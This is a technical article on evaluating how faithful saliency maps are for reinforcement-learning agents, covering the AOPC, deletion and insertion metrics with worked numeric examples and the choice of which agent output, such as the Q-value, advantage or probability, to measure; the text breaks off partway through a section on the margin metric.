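# Measuring the faithfulness of saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents with perturbation-based metrics

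## Saliency maps, reinforcement learning agents and what faithfulness means

A saliency map scores each feature of a model's input, usually each pixel of an image, by how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. Researchers first drew these maps for image classifiers, as heatmaps laid over a photograph, and now also draw them for reinforcement learning agents, most often ones that play Atari games from the screen. A map is faithful if it matches what the model actually uses, and a heatmap can look convincing without being faithful.

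Perturbation-based metrics are a common way to check whether a saliency map is faithful. An experimenter removes the highest-scoring features from the input in successive steps, for instance by painting them black, and records how much the model's output changes. If the map is faithful, the output should change early and by a large amount. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarizes the result as the average drop in output over the successive removals. The procedure comes from image classification, and applying it to an agent requires several decisions that rarely arise with a classifier.

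### What an agent computes

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting: at each time step it receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. Training pushes it towards actions that increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which fix one action per state, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability. The state is the full situation of the environment, and the observation may show only part of it, though papers on Atari agents often call the screen image the state.

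Three quantities measure how well things stand for an agent that follows a policy $\pi$. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return it can expect from state $s$ onwards. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$, whether or not the policy favours that action, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Both usually discount rewards that arrive later. The state value is then the average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action:

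$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the advantage as what remains of a Q-value once the state value is gone:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the agent usually does in that state. Suppose an agent in a maze can turn left, with a Q-value of 20.3, or right, with a Q-value of 19.7, and takes each turn half the time. The state value is 20, and the advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. Nearly all of the 20.3 reflects how well the game is going, and the decision to go left depends on the remaining 0.3.

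The type of agent determines which of these numbers an experimenter can read from it. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action, and the trained agent plays the action with the highest estimate. It need not output the state value or the advantage separately. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) used DQN agents whose input was the last four frames of the game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels.

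In an actor-critic agent, the actor gives a probability for each action and the critic estimates the state value. In the 2017 workshop paper *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues studied agents whose last layer had $n+1$ units, one for each of the game's $n$ actions and one for the critic. They could therefore draw one saliency map for the actor and another for the critic, and the two often highlighted different parts of the screen. The agents also had a recurrent layer that carried information from earlier frames, so a map of the current frame covers only part of what went into a decision.

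A continuous-control policy outputs amounts, such as torques, steering angles or forces, rather than choosing from a list of actions. One test case in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Each output is a number between −1 and 1 that lowers a muscle's activation, leaves it unchanged or raises it. A fall in such a number is hard to interpret because −0.8 is a strong command and 0 is no change, so Beylier and colleagues used 0 as the reference point. Huber and colleagues, who worked only with discrete actions, note that continuous actions would require further adjustments to the saliency methods they tested.

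### How researchers make saliency maps

Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the output. They are fast and have an exact mathematical meaning. They were the usual tool for agents before 2017, but Greydanus and colleagues found the resulting maps hard to read over whole games. They attributed this to the fact that changing a screen along the gradient tends to make it look less like a real game screen.

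Relevance propagation works backwards through the network. In its best-known form, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the output value is a fixed stock of relevance, and each neuron $j$ hands its share $R_j$ down to the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $q_{ij}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. The method needs access to the inside of the network, and the researcher chooses the rule for computing $q_{ij}$.

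Perturbation methods change part of the input and watch the output. They need nothing but the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work on any architecture, at the price of running the network many times per map. Four of them recur in the literature on agents:

- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small square of a single colour over the frame and scores the pixels under it by how far the output for the chosen action falls.
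- Noise Sensitivity, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, blurs a small round region instead. The score is half the squared distance between the full list of action outputs before and after, so every action counts, including those that the agent did not take.
- RISE multiplies the frame by a large number of random masks (Huber and colleagues tried 500 to 3,000). A pixel scores high if the output tended to be high when the mask left that pixel visible.
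- LIME cuts the frame into superpixels, patches of similar colour, and deletes them in random combinations. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the output from which patches are present, and the regression weights become the scores.

Perturbation has two uses in this subject that are easy to confuse. Occlusion Sensitivity and the other methods on the list perturb the input to make a saliency map, while a perturbation-based metric perturbs it to check a finished map. That map can come from any method, including LRP and gradients.

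Different methods often give different maps for the same decision. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to hidden assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and conclude that no method is free of them. If so, two maps can disagree without either being faulty. A gradient map measures sensitivity to tiny changes in a pixel, while a black-square map measures the effect of the pixel going dark, and a network can be sensitive to only one of these changes.

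### Faithful to the model, plausible to a person

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires an explanation to mark every image region that substantially influences the model's output, and no other region. Without the second condition, a map that highlighted the whole screen would count as faithful, though it would be useless. Some authors, including Huber and colleagues, prefer the term fidelity. Plausibility, by contrast, is whether the map makes sense to the person looking at it.

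A saliency map's faithfulness is easy to confuse with how convincing people find it. Greydanus and colleagues found that their maps helped non-experts tell sound agents from unsound ones, but Huber and colleagues object that user studies on their own may only measure how convincing a map looks. They make a similar point about a study of chess agents that compared the highlighted pieces with those that human experts thought important. A high score in that study means that the map agrees with the experts, but the agent may have relied on something else.

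A saliency map can look sensible to people and still misrepresent what an agent uses. Huber and colleagues trained a DQN on the Atari version of Pac-Man and drew maps with five methods. Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity, RISE and LIME all frequently highlighted the score display, which a player does not need in order to choose a direction. SARFA, a method designed to isolate the choice of one particular action, did not highlight it in any of the Pac-Man maps they looked at. The score is a good sign of how the game is going, and a DQN's Q-values contain an estimate of that. If the network uses the score, a map of the Q-value that highlights only Pac-Man and the ghosts is wrong, even though most people would trust it over one that also highlights the display.

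Huber and colleagues did not alter the displayed score to test whether an agent uses it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already done so in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, using Amidar, a similar maze game, and an actor-critic agent whose saliency maps often highlighted the score as strongly as the player. They reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from about 3,000. Reward changed in all four conditions, typically because the agent died early. The agent therefore did depend on the display, and the odd-looking map was right to that extent. The maps were much less useful for anything more detailed. The display stayed about as salient as before under every change, and the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274.

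Greydanus and colleagues built a case where they knew in advance what a correct saliency map should highlight. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong agent would make, and trained new agents to copy those moves. Control agents got random hints. Both groups performed at or above human baselines and appeared to play alike, but the hinted agents' maps centred on the hint pixels, a part of the screen with no meaning in the game. The researchers acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it convincingly shows that a map can look odd and still be correct.

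A convincing saliency map can also mislead. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. Atrey and colleagues show a map that highlights the tunnel, suggesting that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. But when they mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side, the highlight did not move with it, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too.

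That experiment contradicted the hypothesis about tunnels, but the map may still have been accurate for the original frame. Huber and colleagues raise this as a general problem with the approach, because when a hypothesis drawn from a map turns out false, the map may be bad or the reader may have misread it. A perturbation-based metric doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation, since it needs only the ranking of the pixels and the agent's output. However, it can't explain why the pixels it identifies matter.

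The same benchmark also has evidence that a map itself can be unfaithful, rather than misread. Huber and colleagues replaced the learned weights of a DQN with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the maps each time. Noise Sensitivity, which had passed the hint-pixel test, produced maps that changed little when the output layer became random, though that layer has the most direct effect on the choice of action. The likely cause is the scoring rule that counts every action, because the maps depended far more on the weights once Huber and colleagues scored only the chosen action.

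Few people who draw conclusions from such maps have tested those conclusions. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found that the papers gave further experimental evidence for only 3 of the claims.

### Where an agent differs from an image classifier

An image classifier's output for "dog" is, roughly, its confidence that the picture contains a dog. If the output falls when the experimenter blacks out the ears, the ears mattered to the label. A DQN's Q-value is harder to interpret because it reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. In the maze example above, blacking out the score display might lower both Q-values from about 20 to about 12 and leave the gap between them at 0.6. Both values have dropped by 40 per cent, but the agent still turns left. Whether the display mattered depends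 on whether the experimenter wants to explain the agent's estimate of the situation or its choice of action. Actor-critic agents have a separate output for each, which helps, but the experimenter still has to choose which one to measure.

The inputs also differ. A classifier comes with a test set of separate images, but an agent's states have to be taken from a stream of play, as Huber and colleagues did with 1,000 states per game. Neighbouring states are nearly identical. If the agent sees a stack of four frames that moves forward by one, consecutive observations share three frames. A thousand such states hold much less information than a thousand unrelated photographs, so an average over them can look more certain than it is. The agent's behaviour also determines which states appear, so an agent that dies early never supplies states from late in the game. The reward that makes an action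 sensible may also come long afterwards, with nothing on the current screen to indicate it.

The last difference is in the model. An agent collects its own training data, so a chance difference early in training changes what it sees next, and two runs of the same algorithm with different random seeds can produce different policies. An agent's reward is also a poor guide to what it relies on. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout and used LRP to measure how much relevance fell on each object. LRP assigned about 60 per cent of the relevance to the bricks for agents trained with QR-DQN, a variant of DQN, and about 20 per cent for agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO, although all three groups scored around 400 points. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and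 PPO agents performed as before.

That result is about differences between algorithms. Within one algorithm, the ten agents were fairly similar, which is mildly reassuring, although adding up relevance by object is much coarser than ranking pixels. Most earlier work can't show whether agents trained with the same algorithm are similar because, as Beylier and colleagues point out, it typically uses a handful of frames from a single trained agent. Huber and colleagues used far more frames, but also only one DQN per game.

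## How the area over the perturbation curve is computed for an image classifier

An image classifier raises few of the complications that come with an agent. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, devised the AOPC for this case. To score a saliency method, the experimenter works through these steps:

1. Run the classifier on an image and note the class it predicts, with its probability.
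2. Draw the saliency map for that class and rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Remove the top feature, or the top group of features, by overwriting it with a replacement value such as black or noise.
4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability of the original class, even if another class now has a higher one.
5. Remove the next group from the already altered image, and carry on for a chosen number of removals.
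6. Average the drops in probability, first along the sequence and then over all the images.

The experimenter computes the saliency map once, on the original image, and uses its ranking for every removal. The perturbation curve plots the recorded probabilities against the number of removals. The test needs no human labels because the curve tracks the probability of the class the network predicted.

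### The formula

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big)\right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

$x^{(0)}$ is the untouched image, and $x^{(k)}$ is that image after $k$ removals. The decision function $f$ turns an input into the single number the experimenter tracks, in this case the probability of the originally predicted class. $L$ is the number of removals. The angle brackets mean the average over the images in the data set, whose distribution is $p(x)$. The divisor is $L+1$ because the curve has that many points, counting the untouched image.

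Samek and colleagues start the sum at $k=0$, while *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) starts it at $k=1$. The result is the same because the $k=0$ term, $f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(0)})$, is zero. For a single image, the formula gives the starting output minus the average height of the curve. This value can be negative if the removals raise the output.

A faithful map should give a large AOPC when the experimenter removes the most relevant features first (MoRF) and a small AOPC when the experimenter removes the least relevant features first (LeRF). Under LeRF, the output should stay close to its original value for as long as possible.

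### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" with probability 0.9, and an experimenter divides the pixels into three groups, A, B and C. A saliency map ranks A first, B second and C last. These invented numbers give the probability of "dog" after every possible removal:

| Groups removed | None | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
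| Probability of "dog" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In MoRF order the outputs are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the drops are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}=\frac{0.4+0.6+0.7}{4}=0.425$$

In LeRF order the outputs are 0.9, 0.88, 0.8 and 0.2:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{LeRF}}=\frac{0.02+0.1+0.7}{4}=0.205$$

Three groups have six possible orders. The outputs averaged over all six are 0.9, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2, which gives a random baseline of about 0.338.

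The MoRF score of 0.425 has to be compared with the random baseline of 0.338, because this classifier loses confidence whichever groups are removed. The score is above the baseline, so the features at the top of the ranking matter more to the output than features picked at random. The LeRF score is well below the baseline, so the features ranked last matter less than average. A map could pass one of these tests and fail the other, for instance by finding the most important region but ordering everything else badly. The difference between the MoRF and LeRF scores, here 0.22, reflects both ends of the ranking. Samek and colleagues call it the area between perturbation curves.

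A real image has too many features to try every order, so experimenters sample some of the orders. Tomsett and colleagues drew 100 random orders and scored each one on every image.

The map in the example does not have the highest possible AOPC. Removing A, then C, then B gives outputs of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2 and a higher score of 0.4375. Removing C alone lowers the output by only 0.02, but removing it after A lowers the output by 0.25, as if C were a backup for A. Even an excellent attribution rule can fail to find this better order. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders. The values here are about 0.51 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.07 for C, so C again ranks last. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves that sorting by Shapley value need not give the best order in such tests, although it does for models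 like logistic regression, where the output is an increasing function of a plain sum. When features interact, a slightly higher AOPC doesn't always mean a better account of what each feature contributes.

### Removing regions instead of pixels

Samek and colleagues removed square regions rather than single pixels. They divided each image into non-overlapping blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the blocks by their heatmap scores, and overwrote them one after another with random colours drawn from a uniform distribution. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the prediction score. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7 per cent of the image, and repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance in the colours.

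The study used 5,040 images from each of three data sets to compare a random order with gradient maps, LRP and deconvolution, an older backward method. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three data sets. Gradient maps did worse than the random order on the SUN397 data set, which the study could not have shown without that baseline. The researchers suggest that the gradients were unreliable on SUN397 because the classifier had been trained on a different collection of photographs.

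The lead over random order was also much larger on ImageNet photographs than on the other two sets. Samek and colleagues attribute the smaller lead on those sets to cluttered scenes, where evidence for the class is almost everywhere and a random order therefore also does well. This makes AOPC values hard to compare across data sets, or across Atari games with very different screens.

Choosing a block size means guessing the scale of the features that matter, so Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels instead. Their images were only 32 by 32 pixels, though, so each pixel covered about 0.1 per cent of the image, not far from the share a 9 by 9 block covers in a large photograph.

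### Deletion and insertion

Many later papers report areas under the curve instead of AOPC. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two of them along with the saliency method of the same name. The deletion curve starts from the full image and removes pixels from most to least important, and a small area is good. The insertion curve starts from a fully perturbed image and restores the pixels in the same order. A large area is good for insertion, because a few well-chosen pixels should be enough to recover the prediction. Both curves run until every pixel has changed.

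When a classifier's confidence drops from near one to near zero, the deletion area approximates the fraction of pixels that must be removed before the classifier no longer recognises the object at all. Hama and colleagues show a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, or about 27 per cent of the pixels. On ImageNet with a ResNet50 classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727 for their own RISE maps. Sliding-window occlusion did worse on both measures, scoring 0.142 and 0.662.

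Deletion is MoRF removal under another name. If the area is the average height of the curve, then for one image

$$\text{deletion area}=f(x^{(0)})-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\mathrm{MoRF}}$$

In the example this is 0.9 − 0.425 = 0.475. Many programs use the trapezoidal rule, which gives the first and last points half weight, and would return 0.45 here. The difference shrinks as the steps get smaller.

Insertion corresponds to LeRF, because inserting the $k$ most important of $d$ features leaves the same image as removing the $d-k$ least important ones (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*). In the example, restoring A, B and C in turn takes the classifier's output from 0.2 to 0.8, 0.88 and then 0.9, which is the LeRF curve in reverse. The average height of this curve is 0.695, or 0.9 minus the LeRF score of 0.205. *For Those Who Believe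 in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. In the example this score is again 0.22, the same as the area between the perturbation curves.

These identities hold only if both tests use the same replacement value and remove every feature. Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately used different replacements, deleting to a constant colour but inserting into a blurred copy of the image. They explain that the classifier can label an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon. With their settings, the insertion score can't be worked out from a LeRF curve and has to be measured separately.

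| Score | Starting input | First change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | Full image | Remove the highest-ranked features | Higher |
| AOPC, LeRF | Full image | Remove the lowest-ranked features | Lower |
| Deletion area | Full image | Remove the highest-ranked features | Lower |
| Insertion area | Fully perturbed image | Restore the highest-ranked features | Higher |

A metric's name does not reliably indicate whether higher or lower scores are better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion score" computed by removing the least relevant pixels first and taking the area under the resulting curve, so higher is better. A reader who assumed the usual definition would reverse the ranking of methods.

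Deletion and insertion can also disagree about which of two maps is better. For example, a map that ranks the groups A, C, B scores better on deletion than the map that ranks them A, B, C (0.4625 against 0.475), but worse on insertion (0.655 against 0.695). In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove the same kind of reversal for two related criteria, one that removes the selected features and one that keeps only those features. They argue that such criteria test different claims about the model, so an evaluator has to justify the choice between them.

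*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) both prefer deletion, arguing that it tests the model near the original image, whereas insertion mostly tests it near an artificial background. The first paper also found that its own method did better on deletion with a fine grid of patches and better on insertion with a coarse one. Reporting only one of the two areas may therefore favour sharp maps over smooth ones, or the reverse.

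### Step size and stopping point

The score depends on how many features go at each step and on when the experimenter stops. Stopping the example early gives these values of AOPC:

| Removals ($L$) | MoRF | Random | LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.217 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.338 | 0.205 |

All three columns rise with $L$, so two AOPC values are comparable only if they share the same $L$ and step size. The ratio of the MoRF score to the random score falls from 2 at $L=1$ to about 1.26 at $L=3$. Every order must end at the same fully perturbed image, so the late steps bring this ratio closer to 1.

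Gevaert and colleagues have another reason for stopping at 15 per cent of the pixels. The more pixels are removed, the less the image resembles the network's training images. However, a MoRF score then covers only the top of the ranking. Hama and colleagues prefer to change every feature, which gives the curve a fixed end point and makes its area easier to analyse. Stopping early seems better for checking the bright spots on a heatmap. To support a claim about the whole ranking, the experimenter has to extend the curve or add a LeRF test.

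Large steps hide the order inside each group. If the experimenter removed A, B and C together, every map would score 0.35. For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses steps of 1 per cent, or 502 pixels, which gives a curve of 101 points. On much larger images the relevant evidence may fill less than 0.01 per cent of the picture, and a single linear step could remove all of it. For these images the study therefore spaces the steps logarithmically, with small ones first.

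Using very fine steps may have little benefit. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas, approximating the curves with 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps. Results improved up to 16 steps and barely changed at 32. These curves were used as a training objective for photographs, so the result is only a rough guide to how many steps an evaluation needs.

Settings chosen for photographs do not transfer directly to Atari. On the 84 by 84 frames that Huber and colleagues used, a 9 by 9 block covers about 1.1 per cent of the screen, seven times its share of the images in the original AOPC study. It would hide the ball in Breakout and everything around it.

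### A correlation instead of a curve

AOPC uses only the order of the features and ignores the size of their scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, compare the sizes too. In the version that Tomsett and colleagues tested, the experimenter removes one pixel $i$ from the untouched image $x$ to get $x_i$, records the drop $\Delta_i=f(x)-f(x_i)$, and puts the pixel back before removing the next one. The score is the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between these drops and the relevance scores $R_i$, averaged over images:

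$$F=\big\langle\rho(R,\Delta)\big\rangle_{p(x)}$$

Removing A, B and C separately lowers the output by 0.4, 0.18 and 0.02. A saliency map that scores them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0.96 with those drops. A map that scores them 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 has the same ranking and so the same AOPC, but its correlation is 0.83 because it scores B nearly as high as A.

The measure never removes two features together, so it records that C is worth 0.02 but misses the 0.25 that C is worth once A is removed. Such redundancy is common in images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Tomsett and colleagues applied the measure to 100 randomly chosen pixels per image and found mean correlations close to zero for every saliency method. The maps may all have been poor, or removing one pixel may be too small a change to measure anything useful. Gevaert and colleagues describe a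 variant, Sensitivity-n, that removes random sets of $n$ pixels and correlates the drop with the sum of their scores, so it registers some joint effects.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could remove a feature more cleanly by setting its coefficient to zero, because their model adds up separate contributions from each feature. An ordinary network has no such coefficient for each feature, so this test, like AOPC, needs a replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of saliency methods under deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to the value chosen.

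### What the classifier setting takes for granted

The formula assumes a decision function with a natural scale. A class probability lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that the evidence for the class is gone. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) can therefore say that a good insertion area is close to 1 and a good deletion area close to 0. Not all classifier studies use this scale. Gevaert and colleagues use logits, the unbounded scores from which a network computes its probabilities. A Q-value is also unbounded, and it may be negative from the start for an agent that expects to lose points, so a change towards zero has no particular meaning.

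Regression models, which predict a quantity such as a house price, have the same difficulty. Hama and colleagues found that the curves for these models can be much less steady than those for classifiers, and that neither end is usually near zero. They measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its end points. With this measure, a random order has an expected score of zero if the features do not interact. This deals with an arbitrary starting level, but the evaluator still has to choose which output to follow. For networks that output boxes as well as labels, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) tracked a similarity score between the original detection and the detections on the altered image.

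The average over $p(x)$ is easiest to interpret when the images are independent. Tomsett and colleagues resampled 10,000 separate test images and got very narrow confidence intervals for the mean AOPC, although the scores of individual images varied widely. Such intervals would be too narrow for consecutive game frames, because the frames are nearly identical. Classifier studies can also filter their test sets. *What Pixels Are Enough?*, for example, includes only correctly classified images. Experimenters usually can't filter an agent's states this way because they have no list of correct actions.

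The formula does not average over models, because the classifier is fixed and only the maps differ. But AOPC also depends on the network. Samek and colleagues computed it at successive stages of training for a small image classifier and found that it rose with the network's performance, which they saw as a possible way to judge networks without labels. This dependence complicates comparisons between trained agents, because one agent can have a higher AOPC than another even if the saliency method describes both equally well.

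## Which output of the agent to measure

The AOPC formula doesn't specify the decision function $f$. An agent has many more candidates for $f$ than an image classifier does, and the same saliency map can score well on one and no better than random on another. Papers often don't report which $f$ they used. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), a study of models with structured outputs, found that the choice of which number to explain mattered about as much as the choice between variants of a saliency method.

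Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things to explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction with a road sign that gives the direction and distance to its destination. The sign points right and the car turns right, but the route to the left is just as long. The direction on the sign therefore explains the car's behaviour but doesn't affect the outcome. The distance may not influence the steering, but it helps predict the journey time. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier work on agents often confused behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

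Action probabilities describe behaviour, while Q-values and state values are predictions of return. Measuring an outcome requires a different kind of test, in which the agent acts on the altered input.

### A worked example

Suppose a DQN has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9 and 8, so it chooses the first. Removing region A, perhaps a score display, lowers all three values by 4, and the agent still chooses the first action. Removing region B, perhaps an enemy that blocks the second action, raises that action's value to 11, so the agent switches to it. Removing region C, perhaps a bonus in the direction of the third action, lowers that action's value to 2 and leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

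| Decision function | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Q-values | 10, 9, 8 | 6, 5, 4 | 10, 11, 8 | 10, 9, 2 |
| Q-value of the first action | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Advantage (Q-value minus mean) | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Softmax probability | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Log-probability | −0.41 | −0.41 | −1.35 | −0.31 |
| Margin over the best rival | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
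| Divergence from the intact distribution | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| State value (largest Q-value) | 10 | 6 | 11 | 10 |

A saliency map that ranks feature A first would look faithful if the experimenter measured the Q-value, but unfaithful if they measured the softmax probability. Both results would be correct, because A affects the agent's estimate of its situation but not its choice of action.

### Keeping the action fixed

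The Q-value, advantage, probability and margin in the table are all computed for the first action, even after removing B makes the second one better. Huber and colleagues also record the output for the action the agent chose on the unperturbed screen. Classifier studies such as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly measure the output for the original class.

Region B shows why. If the experimenter tracked whichever action was currently most probable, removing B would raise the tracked probability from 0.67 to 0.71. The agent would seem to have become more confident, even though it had switched to another action.

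A saliency map also explains a particular action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) shows separate maps for the three best moves in one chess position. A pawn on g7 stands out only in the map for a queen move that protects it. The metric therefore has to measure the output for the action that the map explains. With a stochastic policy, this may be an action that the agent sampled by chance and rarely takes.

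With classifiers, evaluators must also choose between measuring the predicted class and the correct one, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists this choice among the decisions that affect the result. For an agent, the chosen action is the natural default. But in board games, removing a piece can make the chosen move illegal. Puri and colleagues handle this by comparing only moves that are legal both before and after the removal.

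### Q-value and advantage

In the formulas below, $x$ is the altered input, $x^{(0)}$ is the intact one, and $\hat a$ is the action chosen on $x^{(0)}$. The Q-value is the simplest candidate for a DQN:

$$f_Q(x)=q(x,\hat a)$$

It fails in both directions in the example. It falls by 4 when the experimenter removes A, which has no effect on the choice, and stays still when the experimenter removes B, which reverses it. Huber and colleagues therefore measure an estimate of the advantage as well, subtracting the mean Q-value over the set of actions $\mathcal A$:

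$$f_A(x)=q(x,\hat a)-\bar q(x),\qquad \bar q(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}q(x,a)$$

This estimate differs from the theoretical advantage. A DQN that always plays the best action has a state value equal to its largest Q-value, so the true advantage of the chosen action is zero on the intact input. Subtracting the mean compares the chosen action with one picked at random, which is more informative, but the result also depends on the values of actions the agent would never choose. Removing C makes a bad action worse, and the estimated advantage rises from 1 to 3 although the gap between the two best actions is unchanged. In a game with many useless actions, changes in their values could dominate the score.

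Huber and colleagues use the Q-value as their measure of state value, but it is only an approximation. The Q-value of the chosen action is the sum of the mean and the estimated advantage:

$$q(x,\hat a)=\bar q(x)+f_A(x)$$

Removing B raises the mean from 9 to 9.67 and lowers the advantage by the same amount, so the Q-value stays at 10. AOPC is an average of drops, so the AOPC of the Q-value is the sum of the AOPCs of the mean and the advantage, unless one of them is rescaled. A good score on the Q-value could therefore come from either part. To test only the agent's estimate of its situation, an experimenter could track $\bar q$ or the largest Q-value instead.

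### Probabilities, logits and the scale of rewards

A policy-gradient agent with discrete actions computes a logit for each action, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Beechey and colleagues use the action probability to explain the behaviour of such agents. An experimenter can apply the same formula to a DQN's Q-values:

$$p(\hat a|x)=\frac{\exp\big(q(x,\hat a)/T\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(q(x,a)/T\big)}$$

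The temperature $T$ is usually 1. The probability depends only on the differences between Q-values, so region A has no effect on it and region B has a large effect. However, the experimenter has to introduce this probability, because a DQN doesn't use it to choose actions.

The result therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the Q-values of the same policy become 100, 90 and 80. The first action is still the best, but its softmax probability rises from 0.67 to more than 0.9999. If removing a region then halves the lead over the second action, giving Q-values of 100, 95 and 80, the probability falls only to about 0.993. If the designer divides the rewards by 10 instead, the intact probability is 0.37, and even removing B lowers it only to 0.34. Huber and colleagues scaled their rewards so that the smallest possible reward was 1, and any softmax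 over those agents' Q-values depends on that decision. The same problem arises with chess engines, because evaluations in hundredths of a pawn are a hundred times larger than evaluations in whole pawns.

For this reason, a study that applies a softmax to Q-values should report the reward scale and the temperature. Choosing a temperature that keeps typical probabilities well away from 0 and 1 would help, but the choice would still be arbitrary.

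Logits avoid this saturation, but they have the same weakness as Q-values, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the policy. If 10, 9 and 8 were logits, removing A would lower the first by 4 without changing any probability. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) treats the Q-value before or after the softmax as interchangeable options for a saliency method to explain, but the two can give very different results when a region changes every action's value.

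The log-probability, $\log p(\hat a|x)$, keeps falling after the probability is close to zero. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.01, so the late steps can dominate the average even though the agent is already unlikely to take the action. The log-probability suits outputs whose probability is tiny from the start. *Saliency-R1* (2026), for example, uses the average log-likelihood of a vision-language model's own response in its deletion and insertion tests. For an agent with a handful of actions, the plain probability is easier to interpret.

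### Comparing the chosen action with its rivals

The margin compares the chosen action with the best of the others:

$$m(x)=q(x,\hat a)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}q(x,a)$$

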